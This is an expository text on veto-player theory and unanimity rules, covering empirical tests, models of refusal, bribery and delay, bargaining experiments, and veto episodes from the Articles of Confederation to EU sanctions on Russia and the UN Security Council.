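In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis tested his theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Of these, 75 were significant. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer significant laws, while those that stayed in office longer or differed more from their predecessors passed more.

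The most divided government passed about one law fewer on average than a single-party government, a noticeable difference since 75 laws amount to only five per country over the period. But Ganghof (2003) points out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that the result depends heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and Britain, and would not be statistically significant without them.

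The table gives the main findings of tests on other subjects by Amie Kreppel, Tsebelis and Eric Chang, Thomas Bräuninger, Conley and Bekafigo, Boockmann, and Becher (*Constraining Ministerial Power*, 2009). The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

| Study | Countries and years | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreppel | Italy, 1950s to 1990s | All bills, major and minor | Fewer laws with more parties in government |
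| Tsebelis and Chang | 19 OECD countries, 1973–1990 | Changes in budgets | Fewer changes with more distance between veto players |
| Bräuninger | 19 OECD countries, about 30 years | Changes in government spending | Veto players had a substantial effect |
| *Constraining Ministerial Power* | 20 OECD countries, 1973–2000 | Unemployment insurance and job protection | Veto players constrained ministers |
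| Conley and Bekafigo | Ireland, 1949–2000 | Significant bills | Only a marginal effect of distance |
| Boockmann | 17 industrial democracies | Ratification of 52 international labour conventions | No support for the theory |

Budget deficits provide a sharper test because two theories predict different outcomes. Many economists have argued that divided governments run larger deficits. Tsebelis predicts that they keep whatever deficits they are used to, which were high in Italy and low in Switzerland and Germany. The studies reviewed in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) favour Tsebelis. Countries with many veto players tended to stay with their old pattern, whether the deficit was high or low, and inflation was similarly persistent.

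Angelova and colleagues ran a much larger test. They collected about 5,600 important reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in thirteen West European countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, mainly from more than a thousand country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit. When they analysed all types of government together, they found no support for the theory.

They did find the predicted effect in minimal winning cabinets, the coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. There, a greater distance between the most extreme parties meant fewer reforms. They found no such effect in oversized coalitions, which can lose a party and keep their majority, or in minority governments, which need votes from outside. This makes sense if the theory is about parties whose consent is indispensable, since only in minimal winning cabinets is the agreement of every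 governing party both necessary and sufficient to pass a law. But it also means researchers cannot simply count the parties in a government.

Governments of all kinds introduced more reforms when economic conditions were poor. We would expect this from the line example, because a large enough shock moves even the most reluctant player past the status quo.

The American evidence fits the theory less well. David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis replies that most major laws need support from both parties anyway, because ending a Senate filibuster takes sixty of a hundred votes. This is plausible, but he had to count the Senate differently to fit Mayhew's finding.

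### Ganghof's objections

Ganghof worries that researchers can nearly always construct a veto-player explanation after the event. If a player's preferences are inferred only from his actions, they cannot independently explain those actions. When the supposedly all-powerful British government made concessions on pension reform, for instance, the political scientist Giuliano Bonoli divided the executive into several players so that the theory still worked. Ganghof thinks the government may have learned that its original plan would cost too much money or lose too many votes.

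Statistical studies have a similar problem, because nobody can directly measure what a party wants on each law. Tsebelis relied mainly on fixed expert ratings of where parties stood from left to right. Ganghof argues that if the labour-law test had failed, scholars would probably have blamed the ratings and kept the theory. He concludes that it may be better to treat veto-player theory as a framework for building explanations than as a theory that data can refute.

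Ganghof also doubts that preferences stay fixed during a shock. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that after the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, countries with more than one veto player made smaller tax cuts. Tsebelis cites the large cuts by Labor governments in Australia and New Zealand as evidence that a single governing party can adapt quickly. But these parties did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich, so Ganghof thinks the shock had changed their beliefs about which policies would work. If it changed beliefs across the political spectrum, the number of veto players may no longer have mattered. The Australian case supports this view, because the Senate also had a veto and the cuts still passed.

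Researchers also disagree about who holds an effective veto. Tsebelis counts every party in an oversized coalition, arguing that ignoring a partner is politically damaging even when its votes aren't needed. Kaare Strøm replies that a small surplus party may have no alternative to the coalition, so its threat to leave is weak. Angelova and colleagues' results seem to support Strøm.

Tsebelis does not count the opposition as a veto player under minority governments. He argues that these governments usually sit near the political centre and control the agenda, so they can find a party that prefers their proposal to the status quo. Ganghof answers that an opposition party may refuse a modest improvement because it would lose votes by helping the government. Suppose policy stands at 5, the government wants 8 and the opposition party whose votes it needs wants 15. In Tsebelis's model the opposition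 accepts 8. But if the party insists that the gap between its position and policy shrink from 10 to 6 or less, it will refuse anything below 9, and the government must offer at least that.

Ganghof calls that 60 per cent a sacrifice ratio. It matters in emergencies too, because a player who hopes to profit from the government's failure may block a policy he prefers to doing nothing. The ratio can exceed 100 per cent when a junior coalition partner accepts a policy slightly worse than the status quo to stay in office.

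Scholars also dispute whether courts make policy harder to change. Tsebelis expects most judges to add no further constraint, since politicians appoint judges whose views they know. But judges and politicians can share a principle and apply it differently. German parties and judges both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. The parties weigh this principle against revenue and votes, while the Constitutional Court looks for a rule it can defend in law. Ganghof finds that the court became a crucial veto player on tax.

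Counting every possible veto player does not solve the problem, because equal formal powers can have very different effects. For decades, small parties held the deciding votes in the Australian Senate. They had almost no chance of governing, so they gained little by making the government fail and usually amended its bills instead of blocking them. A large opposition party with the same votes would have had more reason to obstruct. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) try to account for such differences by rating how much each institution constrained the government in 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015.

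Other researchers have improved the measurements. Jahn built an index that allows both the veto players and their preferences to change over time, though he does not claim to have solved every problem. Luigi Curini and Francesco Zucchini found that their model fitted the evidence considerably better when they counted the opposition parties that supported a minority government as veto players.

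## What requiring everyone's consent does to refusal, delay and bribery

In the veto-player model, each player accepts any proposal he prefers to the status quo, so a policy can change whenever there is an alternative that all of them prefer. Real veto holders sometimes refuse even such proposals, because they misjudge them, hold out for a better share or have been bribed. The more consents a rule requires, the more often one such refusal blocks a change that nearly everyone wants.

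### Refusals by chance

Suppose a chamber of 200 deputies, roughly the size of the Polish one, must agree unanimously, and each deputy independently consents to a good bill with probability 0.995. The chance that all of them consent is 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent, so the chamber rejects nearly two in three good bills even though each deputy refuses only one in 200. To pass 90 per cent of good bills, the deputies could each refuse only about one in 1,900.

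Half of Jan III's Sejms passed laws. The rate would be the same if about one deputy in 290 refused independently, although factions organised many of the real refusals. Mably's plan to require six objectors would have almost eliminated failures caused by independent refusals. Even if one deputy in 200 refused, six or more would object to the same bill less than once in a thousand times.

A strict rule also protects against wrongful decisions, and the trade-off is easier to see in a smaller group. Suppose five people jointly hold an emergency power. Each consents with probability 0.9 when they should use it. When they should not, each consents only if an outsider has corrupted him, which has probability 0.1.

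| Consents required | Needed action goes ahead | Wrongful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% |

Requiring four consents instead of five raises the chance of needed action 729 times as much as it raises the chance of wrongful action. For requiring three instead of four, the ratio is only nine. If needed and wrongful actions are proposed equally often, unanimity is the best rule only when a wrongful action does more than 729 times the harm of a failure to act. Four of five is best when it does between nine and 729 times the harm, and three of five is best when it does less than nine times the harm.

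These figures depend heavily on how independent the holders are. Suppose they all rely on the same adviser, who wrongly advises against needed action 10 per cent of the time. Each still consents with probability 0.9, but now they all consent or all refuse, so needed action goes ahead 90 per cent of the time under every rule. That rate is much higher than before for unanimity but lower for three of five. If the holders are instead rivals who never object at the same time, unanimity lets needed action through only half the time, while four of five always lets it through.

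Shared corruption does more damage, because requiring more consents gives little protection if the same pressure can produce all of them. If one threat or one paymaster reaches all five at once 10 per cent of the time, wrongful action goes ahead 10 per cent of the time even under unanimity. A 1 per cent chance of such a threat still makes wrongful action under unanimity at least a thousand times as likely as the table shows. The Russian troops around the Sejm of 1793 were such a threat.

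### The price of a block

An outsider who wants to stop a decision looks for the person who will stop it for the smallest bribe, rather than waiting for someone to refuse by chance. Suppose one of the 200 deputies would sell a refusal for 1, another for 2, and so on up to 200, and each would charge as much to consent as to refuse.

| Consents required | Refusals that block | Cheapest block | Cheapest passage |
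|---|---|---|---|
| 101 (simple majority) | 100 | 5,050 | 5,151 |
| 134 (two-thirds) | 67 | 2,278 | 9,045 |
| 150 (three-quarters) | 51 | 1,326 | 11,325 |
| 195 (Mably's threshold) | 6 | 21 | 19,110 |
| 200 (unanimity) | 1 | 1 | 20,100 |

Bribing voters to pass a new law costs almost four times as much under unanimity as under simple majority, but bribing them to block one costs about one five-thousandth as much. Unanimity therefore helped the Polish nobles against a king who wanted to buy laws, but not against neighbouring countries that wanted to keep any laws from passing.

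Under unanimity, an outsider can block a decision by bribing one member, so blocking also gets cheaper as the group grows. If each member's price is a random number between 0 and 200, the cheapest member will charge an average of 40 in a group of four, 20 in a group of nine, and 1 in a group of 199. Under majority rule, the outsider has to bribe more members as the group grows, so he pays more.

The threat of punishment can raise these prices, however. If it adds 10 to what every deputy charges, the price of blocking a measure rises from 1 to 11 under unanimity, but only from 5,050 to 6,050 under simple majority. Deterrence therefore raises the price by the largest proportion where one refusal is enough. Money alone also failed to break the Sejms of 1724 and 1726.

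### Counter-offers and conditional bribes

The table assumes only one outsider is buying. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies two buyers who bid in turn, where the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. It finds that buying more than a bare majority can then be cheaper.

Suppose a council of nine decides by simple majority, its members have no views of their own, and an opponent would spend up to 60 to defeat a measure. If a supporter buys only five votes, the opponent needs to win back just one, so the supporter has to pay each of the five members 60, or 300 in all. If he buys all nine votes, the opponent has to win back five, so the supporter needs to pay each member only 12, or 108 in all.

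Under unanimity the opponent needs only one vote to block a measure, so the supporter has to pay all nine members 60 each, or 540 in total. In a chamber of 200, the same protection would cost him 120 under simple majority and 12,000 under unanimity. Supporters of a measure can in principle outbid a hostile ambassador, but under unanimity they have to match his whole budget for every deputy.

The political scientist Jeffrey Banks later found a counterexample to one of the paper's propositions. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), Groseclose and Snyder acknowledged the error and corrected the proposition by adding an assumption about the kind of coalition the winning buyer forms. The council arithmetic does not depend on that proposition.

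*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that an outsider can manipulate a committee at no cost if he can pay differently for decisive votes. Suppose a measure would cost each of the nine council members 10. The outsider promises 11 to any member whose vote for it turns out to be decisive, and a token sum to anyone else who supports it. A member whose vote is decisive gains 1 by accepting. A member whose vote is not decisive cannot stop the measure, so he may as well take the token sum. Because all nine vote for it, no single vote is decisive, and the outsider pays only nine token sums.

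Unanimity defeats this scheme when the outsider wants to pass a proposal, because every member's consent is then decisive and he has to pay all nine of them 11. But it does not help against an outsider who wants to block one. He can promise each member 11 for being the only objector and a token payment for objecting along with others. If all nine object, he again pays only tokens. Under majority rule, the scheme works for both passing and blocking proposals.

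The outsider needs the members to trust his promise, and he needs to see how each one voted. The members must also care about little besides the outcome and the money. Those who would feel ashamed of a bad vote, or lose their seats for it, will want compensation even when their votes change nothing. The members might also agree among themselves to turn him down.

### Why waiting can pay

A veto holder who wants a deal may still delay it, hoping for better terms. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen modelled this in 1991 as a war of attrition. In their model, two groups suffer from a government deficit, and one of them must bear most of the new taxes needed to close it. Neither knows how much the delay is hurting the other, so each waits for the other to give in.

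Suppose two sides must share a bill of 100, and the side that gives in pays 70 while the other pays 30. Outlasting the other side is then worth 40. If delay costs a side 4 a month, it should wait another month as long as it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the other will give in during that month. The side that gives in accepts terms it could have had at the start, and both have paid for the delay. If they had to split the bill equally, neither would gain anything by waiting. If the crisis worsens and delay costs 8 a month, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent, so they are likely to settle sooner.

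The group that suffers least from delay can hold out longest. Luis Miller, Maria Montero and Christoph Vanberg tested a related idea in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (2018), which the University of Nottingham summarises. People bargained over points, and after each rejected proposal the talks might break down, leaving each person with a fallback payment. Under unanimity, people with better fallbacks demanded more and received better offers. Under majority rule, the others were more likely to leave those same people out of the deal, and they could earn significantly less than everyone else.

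Many vetoes can also waste a resource by keeping anyone from using it. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller asked why so many Moscow shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different bodies held the rights to sell a shop, lease it, occupy it and decide its use, and a trader needed them all to agree. Heller called this an anticommons, a resource that nobody uses because too many people can exclude others from it. The term contrasts with a commons, which people wear out because too many of them can use it.

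This can happen even if nobody bluffs or bargains. Suppose 100 traders want market stalls, and the most they would pay is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. A single owner earns most by charging about 50, which fills half the stalls and brings in roughly 2,500. If nine owners must each give permission, and each sets the fee that earns him the most given what the others charge, each will charge about 10. A trader then pays 90 in total, so only about ten stalls are used and the owners earn roughly 900 between them. Each owner ignores the revenue the other eight lose when his fee drives traders away, so both the owners and the traders end up worse off.

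Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* warns of the same danger inside companies. It criticises a consultants' plan under which at least seven committees and teams would oversee a company's use of AI, each presumably able to delay or block a project. If seven bodies each independently approved 90 per cent of good projects, only 48 per cent would get through. The post also argues that members of each committee will assume the other committees have checked the proposal, so all of them may approve it after a superficial look. A company could then face long delays and still get little protection. The post offers no data, and accepts that hospitals or banks may want some deliberate friction.

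### Bargaining experiments

When everyone must consent, a refusal is more likely simply because more people can block a deal. Buchanan and Tullock also expected each person to become harder to satisfy once everyone had a veto. The opposite is plausible too, since a member might not want to be the one person who wrecks a deal.

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 48 Oxford students. In each game, three students divided £20. Each proposed a division and voted on every proposal, and then the computer chose one proposal at random to count. If that proposal had failed, the sum shrank by 10 per cent and they tried again. Half the students played under majority rule, where two votes were enough, and half under unanimity. Each played 15 games for money, with new partners each time.

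Standard theory predicts no delay under either rule. Under majority rule, the proposer should offer one partner about 30 per cent, offer the other nothing, and keep 70. Under unanimity, he should offer each partner about 30 per cent and keep 40.

87 per cent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Part of this gap arose because three people had to agree instead of two, but individual students were also harder to satisfy under unanimity. When offered the smallest share that theory says they should accept, they refused 64 per cent of the time under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. They accepted about nine in ten larger offers under both rules.

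Miller and Vanberg think students refused less under majority rule because a refusal might leave them out of the next proposal. Under unanimity nobody could exclude them, and the few cases where a refusal counted suggest that refusing earned them slightly more. In those cases, students turned down an average of 28 per cent of the original £20 (£5.60), and the next proposal offered them an average of 32 per cent of the remaining £18 (£5.76). Each objector therefore gained about 16 pence on average, while the group lost £2.

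Unanimity also produced much fairer proposals. Nearly all gave everyone at least 30 per cent, while in the later games under majority rule more than three-quarters gave one person nothing. Delay cost fairly little by comparison. Under unanimity, a 30 per cent chance of losing a tenth of the money cost the group 3 per cent on average, against 1.3 per cent under majority rule. A student choosing between the rules might reasonably have preferred unanimity. The choice would be much harder if each failed round destroyed half the money, or if waiting made a disaster more likely.

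The experiment was small, and the difference in passage rates only just reached statistical significance. The students could not talk to each other, so refusal was their only bargaining tactic. But other studies had similar results. John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter found more delay when just one member of a group of three had a veto, and that member took a larger share. Miller and Vanberg again found that unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014). Proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules, but the gap between the rules did not widen as they had expected. This is a reason not to apply the 200-deputy calculation too literally, because people adjust their offers and votes to the rule.

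In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rule. The results were consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's model.

Delay can be worthwhile when the sum to be divided is uncertain, because a larger one may become available. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) examines this case. Under majority rule, a member who fears exclusion next time has a reason to settle too soon, whereas unanimity lets him wait because no deal can pass without him. In theory, unanimity is never less efficient in this setting and is sometimes more so, and the laboratory results supported both predictions. Majority rule did somewhat better than the worst case in theory, because people shared more equally and excluded each other less than assumed in the model.

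### Judging a proposal from scattered evidence

Many groups are trying to work out whether a proposal is good, rather than dividing money, and each member knows something the others don't. Requiring everyone's consent can then prevent members from revealing their doubts.

*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) gives an example with three members. Each privately receives a sign that the proposal is good or bad, and each sign is right two-thirds of the time. They should adopt the proposal if at least two signs are good. Under unanimity, a member with a bad sign reasons that his vote matters only if the other two consent, which suggests that they have good signs. So he sometimes consents against his own evidence. About 88 per cent of the time, the group makes the decision that its combined evidence supports.

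Bouton and colleagues propose a majority rule with a veto. Members can consent, dissent or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. A member with mild doubts can dissent without blocking the proposal, and in this example the group always makes the decision that its evidence supports. A member who opposes the change for private reasons will block it under either rule, so Bouton and colleagues claim an advantage only where the members share a goal.

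*Unanimous rules in the laboratory* (2017) tested unanimous voting with 864 participants in Bonn. Groups of nine had to guess whether a computer had chosen a red or a blue jar. Each member saw one ball from the chosen jar, which matched the jar's colour 70 per cent of the time. Red was the status quo, so under unanimity the group chose blue only if all nine voted for it. Members could not talk before voting, and everyone earned more if the group was right.

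In a second version, a red ball was much stronger evidence. The blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, and the red jar held 30 red and 70 blue. A single red ball made the red jar more likely even when eight others were blue. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the second half of the sessions. Some mistakes were unavoidable, because even a group that pooled its evidence perfectly could draw a misleading set of balls.

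| Rule | Wrong when both colours were equally informative | Wrong when one red ball was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

In the first version, nearly all the extra mistakes under unanimity were failures to choose blue. Bouton and colleagues estimate that when five members saw blue balls and four saw red, groups would have chosen blue only 4 per cent of the time. Members with a red ball blocked blue 47 per cent of the time, twice as often as the theory predicted. Even members with a blue ball blocked it 8 per cent of the time. If those refusals were independent, a group of nine members who had all seen blue balls would have chosen blue only about 48 per cent of the time.

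When a single red ball was decisive, unanimity did about as well as majority with a veto (the difference was not statistically significant) and far better than simple majority. A veto is useful when one member may discover a fatal fault that the others have missed, but harmful when members have only weak evidence and no milder way to object.

The labels on the choices mattered too. Another treatment kept the rule of majority with a veto, but the button marked "red" now cast a veto, and members had to press "abstain" to register ordinary dissent. In the first version of the game, mistakes rose from 12.7 to 36.3 per cent, and members with a red ball vetoed 28 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent.

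Bouton and colleagues recommend that bodies now using unanimity adopt majority rule with a veto. This would reduce honest mistakes but do nothing about bribery. The change may also be less useful where members can talk before voting, since Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv found in 2011 that such discussion largely removed the gap between unanimity and majority rule.

In one experiment with discussion, unanimity did clearly better than majority rule. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, consider members who personally benefit from voting a certain way, whatever the committee decides. For example, an expert on a drug panel may vote against a useful drug to avoid blame for side effects. Under majority rule, he can hope the others will approve it anyway.

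In an experiment in Berlin, 186 people voted in committees of three. Each member received a private signal favouring red or blue that was right 60 per cent of the time, sent the others a message about it and then voted. All three gained if the committee chose correctly, but anyone who voted red received a bonus. Blue was the best choice only when all three had blue signals. Under the unanimity rule, members had up to three attempts to agree, and the result was red if they failed.

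When blue was the best choice, committees chose it 83 per cent of the time under unanimity and about 60 per cent under majority rule. When red was best, the two rules did equally well. Majority rule encouraged some members to lie. They claimed to have seen a blue sign so that the others would vote blue, then voted red themselves and collected the bonus. Breitmoser and Valasek estimate that 20 to 26 per cent of members did this under majority rule and practically none did under unanimity, where a single red vote blocked a blue decision.

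In this case, requiring everyone's consent made it easier to abandon the default, because no member could rely on another to cast the unpopular vote. But the committees had only three members, who all wanted the right answer and could try again without penalty.

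## Later bodies that one member could block

A failed vote in these experiments cost people a few pounds or euros. Much more is at stake when governments need one another's consent. The United States in the 1780s, the European Union and the United Nations Security Council all let a single member block decisions about taxes, sanctions or war.

### Rhode Island and the import duty

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, took effect in 1781. Each of the thirteen states had one vote in Congress, and nine had to agree before it could make war, sign a treaty or borrow money. Every state legislature had to consent to any change to the Articles. Congress could not tax, so it had to ask the states for money, and they usually sent far less than it requested.

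In February 1781 Congress sought the power to charge a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts. This required the consent of all thirteen states. By the autumn of 1782 nearly all had agreed, but in November Rhode Island's assembly unanimously refused. It objected that the duty would fall hardest on trading states, bring in collectors who did not answer to the state, and give Congress an income with no time limit. These were serious objections, because Americans had just fought a war over taxes that a distant parliament had set. Congress sent a delegation to Rhode Island, but the delegates turned back when they heard that Virginia had withdrawn its consent.

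Rhode Island also stood to lose revenue. Its ports supplied neighbouring states, so consumers there bore part of any duty it charged for itself. A national duty would have sent that income to Congress.

In 1783 Congress offered better terms, under which the new duty would last only 25 years and the states would appoint the collectors. Rhode Island's refusal had therefore improved the proposal, as defenders of unanimity would expect. By 1786 Congress had stopped paying interest on its loans from France, and every state had agreed in some form except New York, which insisted on conditions that Congress would not accept. New York earned a large income from its harbour, partly at the expense of New Jersey and Connecticut. Local interests are enough to explain both refusals, without supposing that a foreign power paid for them.

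The convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787, to which Rhode Island sent nobody, found a way round the single-state veto. Under the Constitution it drafted, the new government would take effect once nine states had ratified, but only among the states that had done so. In *Federalist* 40, James Madison defended this rule by recalling that a state with one-sixtieth of the American people had blocked what the other twelve wanted. If each state independently accepted nine good proposals in ten, all thirteen would agree on only a quarter of good proposals, but at least nine would agree on 99 per cent.

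The nine states could not bind the other four, but they could pressure them to join. The new Congress passed an import duty in July 1789. Rhode Island finally ratified in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, days after the US Senate passed a bill to ban trade with it.

### A loan that needed Hungary's consent

All 27 members of the European Union must agree on foreign policy decisions, including sanctions. Many other decisions need only a qualified majority, usually at least fifteen governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Kreilinger explains in *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) that governments had to renew the sanctions on Russia unanimously every six months, so any one of them could end existing sanctions as well as block new ones. Under Viktor Orbán, prime minister until 2026, Hungary repeatedly delayed agreement, demanded exemptions and tried to have people removed from the sanctions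 list, according to Népszava's *Rekordméretű orosz szankciós listára készül az EU, Magyarország már nem fenyeget vétóval*.

In December 2025 EU leaders agreed that the EU would borrow €90 billion to lend to Ukraine. Hungary opposed joint debt, so they made only 24 states liable, excluding Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. They did this through enhanced cooperation, a treaty procedure that lets some members go ahead without the rest. The Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* notes that nobody had used it for the EU budget before. But the budget would guarantee the loan, and adjusting the budget still required all 27 governments to agree.

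This gave Hungary a second chance to block the loan. The loan depended on three regulations, only one of which needed unanimity, as ČT24's *Slovensko a Maďarsko odvolaly blokaci balíku sankcí proti Rusku* explains. The member states' ambassadors backed all three on 4 February 2026, and the European Parliament followed a week later. Hungary then blocked one of the texts at the final, formal stage. Deutschlandfunk's *Orban gibt Blockade von Ukraine-Hilfe und Sanktionen auf* (2026) points out that Orbán had already accepted the loan in December.

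Orbán wanted Russian oil to flow again through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine and had stopped supplying Hungary and Slovakia in January. HotNews.ro's *Ungaria renunță la veto, iar UE face un pas major* reports that he accused Ukraine of sabotaging the supply, while Ukraine blamed damage from Russian attacks. The dispute also held up a sanctions package the EU had planned for 24 February, the fourth anniversary of the full-scale invasion.

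Orbán lost the parliamentary election on 12 April. Ten days later, with the pipeline repaired, Hungary dropped its objections, and the EU approved the loan on 23 April, ending what Associated Press' *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) calls months of deadlock. Hungary and Slovakia got their oil supply back. Russia gained a delay of about ten weeks to a loan meant to cover two-thirds of Ukraine's needs for two years. Ukraine had expected to run out of money by spring.

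### Freezing Russian assets by majority

The EU had already found a way to keep Hungary from forcing the release of about €210 billion in frozen Russian central bank assets. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, without a vote in the European Parliament. On 12 December 2025 governments used it to freeze the assets indefinitely. The vote was 25 to 2, according to LaPresse (2025), with Hungary and Slovakia against.

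Before the new rule, one government could have freed the assets by refusing to renew the freeze. Now they stay frozen until a qualified majority votes to release them. The regulation's conditions for release are that Russia ends the war, pays reparations and no longer seriously threatens the EU's economy.

Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp argue in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) that this was unlawful. They say the new freeze was almost identical to the old sanction, so calling it economic policy did not change its main purpose, and the treaties forbid using other powers to get round the unanimity rule for foreign policy. They concede that the other governments had no realistic alternative. A reader, Bruno Immanuel Striebel, replied that the EU's court had allowed foreign policy aims under other treaty articles. Leichsenring and Popp answered that the predominant aim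 is what matters. A successful challenge could also undermine the loan, because the frozen assets secure it. Kreilinger thinks the court would probably leave the freeze in place even if it annulled the regulation.

The workaround also reduced scrutiny. Only nine days passed between proposal and adoption, and Kreilinger found two national parliaments, the Finnish and the Danish, that reported examining the proposal. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the vote should not set a precedent. Kreilinger warned that Hungary might retaliate by vetoing everything else. Hungary did block the loan two months later, but the pipeline dispute is enough to explain that.

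Even with majority voting, the other leaders took Belgium's objections into account. Most of the frozen assets were in Belgium, which feared Russian retaliation if the EU lent them to Ukraine. Belgium could not veto the plan, but the other leaders dropped it and borrowed the money instead. Dimitri Spieker, a lawyer interviewed by the Max Planck Society, calls this a sign of strong solidarity.

### After Orbán

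Péter Magyar's government took office in May 2026 and soon ended Hungary's block on aid to Ukraine. *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid* (Zavadska, 2026) reported in June that Hungary had cleared the way for a €6.6 billion defence package. By October the EU was preparing to sanction about 1,650 more people and organisations, and Népszava found no sign that Hungary would object.

Magyar kept the veto, though. His government let Ukraine open two chapters of its negotiations to join the EU, then blocked one on the internal market and competition. According to *Ungaria pune din nou frână Ucrainei în drumul spre UE*, the government wanted Ukraine to first keep its promises on the Hungarian minority's language, schooling and culture. On 7 October, Euronews reported that Hungary was set to lift the veto (*Hungary set to lift veto on Ukraine's EU membership talks*, 2026).

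Other governments bargained in the same way. According to Népszava's *Elkezdett ragadni az orbáni példa*, which draws on the Financial Times, Greece held up a sanctions package in the summer until it won an exemption for some shipments of Russian liquefied gas, which mattered to its shipowners. In September France asked the EU to take the billionaire Alisher Usmanov off the sanctions list, and Luxembourg then made the same request for Mikhail Fridman.

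The other governments agreed, and in return they got the remaining listings, more than 3,000, renewed for three years instead of six months. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years, lifts restrictions on billionaires* quotes a spokesperson for Ireland, which chaired the talks, calling the deal a "difficult compromise". Latvia strongly opposed removing the two men but abstained, which does not count as a veto. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) notes that the sanctions were due to expire at midnight on 22 September. Vetoing the deal to keep two names on the list would therefore have risked all the others, much as a deputy's veto on the last night of a Sejm risked the whole session's laws.

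The longer term gives governments one chance to demand concessions every three years, instead of six. It also makes each chance more valuable and means that mistakes on the list get fewer regular reviews.

### Capture or national interest

The best evidence that Russia influenced Hungary's veto is a leaked recording that Reuters reported in March 2026. According to Népszava's summary, Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, discussed EU sanctions with his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, including changes that would have suited Moscow. Orbán's government did not deny the recording's contents. But Hungary also had its own reasons for the veto, because it depended heavily on Russian oil and gas, and the Russian state company Rosatom was expanding Hungary's nuclear power station.

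One test is whether the objection ends when the other side meets the demand. In 1720 the tsar wanted the Polish hetmans' grievance to stay unsettled, whereas Hungary lifted its block once the oil flowed, which looks like ordinary bargaining. But the test is weak here because Orbán had already lost the election. The change of government is better evidence. Hungary cannot have ended its dependence on Russian energy within a few months, yet the new government stopped blocking sanctions, so dependence alone did not force the vetoes. That points to Orbán's own policy but does not prove that Russia controlled it.

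Greece was defending a domestic industry. The French and Luxembourg cases are closer to capture, although nobody has suggested bribery. *UE prelungește sancțiunile împotriva Rusiei, dar scoate de pe listă doi oligarhi* cites diplomats who told Reuters that France had told its partners Azerbaijan was using Usmanov's case to put pressure on France over two detained French citizens. Azerbaijan denies this, and France has not confirmed any exchange. The day after Usmanov came off the list, Azerbaijan's president pardoned a Frenchman serving ten years for spying. Fridman was claiming about $16 billion from Luxembourg over his frozen assets. If these accounts are right, outsiders changed the positions of two wealthy, well-governed states by finding something each badly wanted to protect.

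### Why some want to keep unanimity

Orbán's government called unanimity one of the last guarantees of small states' sovereignty, and the EU's voting rules partly support this. Under qualified majority voting, Germany, France and Italy, which have nearly half the EU's population, need only one more government to block a proposal, while a group made up of the smallest states would need thirteen members. Every state would lose its veto if majority voting replaced unanimity, but the large ones would keep something close to it.

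Unanimity also helps with enforcement, since each country's own banks, courts and customs officers have to apply sanctions. In 2015 the EU outvoted four governments on the relocation of refugees, and one of them, Hungary, then took in none of its quota. Despite needing unanimity, the EU had adopted 21 packages of sanctions against Russia by July 2026, though Hungary delayed or diluted several of them.

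Világgazdaság's *Ursula von der Leyen kicsavarta Magyar Péter kezéből Magyarország legfőbb fegyverét* (2026), a sharply partisan article, describes the three-year renewal as a warning to any state that resists the large ones. It adds that Magyar's government needs the European Commission to release withheld EU funds, so Brussels can expect his consent in return. The alleged motive is hard to verify, but pressure can lead a government to consent as well as to veto.

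A veto that protects a small state on vital matters also lets it demand concessions on matters that hardly concern it. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reported on 2 September 2026 that eleven governments had asked in a letter for limits on the veto. They wanted members to abstain more often instead of blocking, and to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes. France and Luxembourg signed the letter in the same month that they obtained the removal of Usmanov and Fridman.

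According to Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes majority voting in EU on sanctions*, the Commission proposes to use existing treaty clauses to move sanctions to majority voting, and to open negotiating chapters with candidate countries by majority too. But governments must agree unanimously to activate those clauses. A single ally can also block the suspension of an accused member's voting rights.

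### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force. A decision needs votes from nine of its fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against it. On procedural questions, any nine votes are enough.

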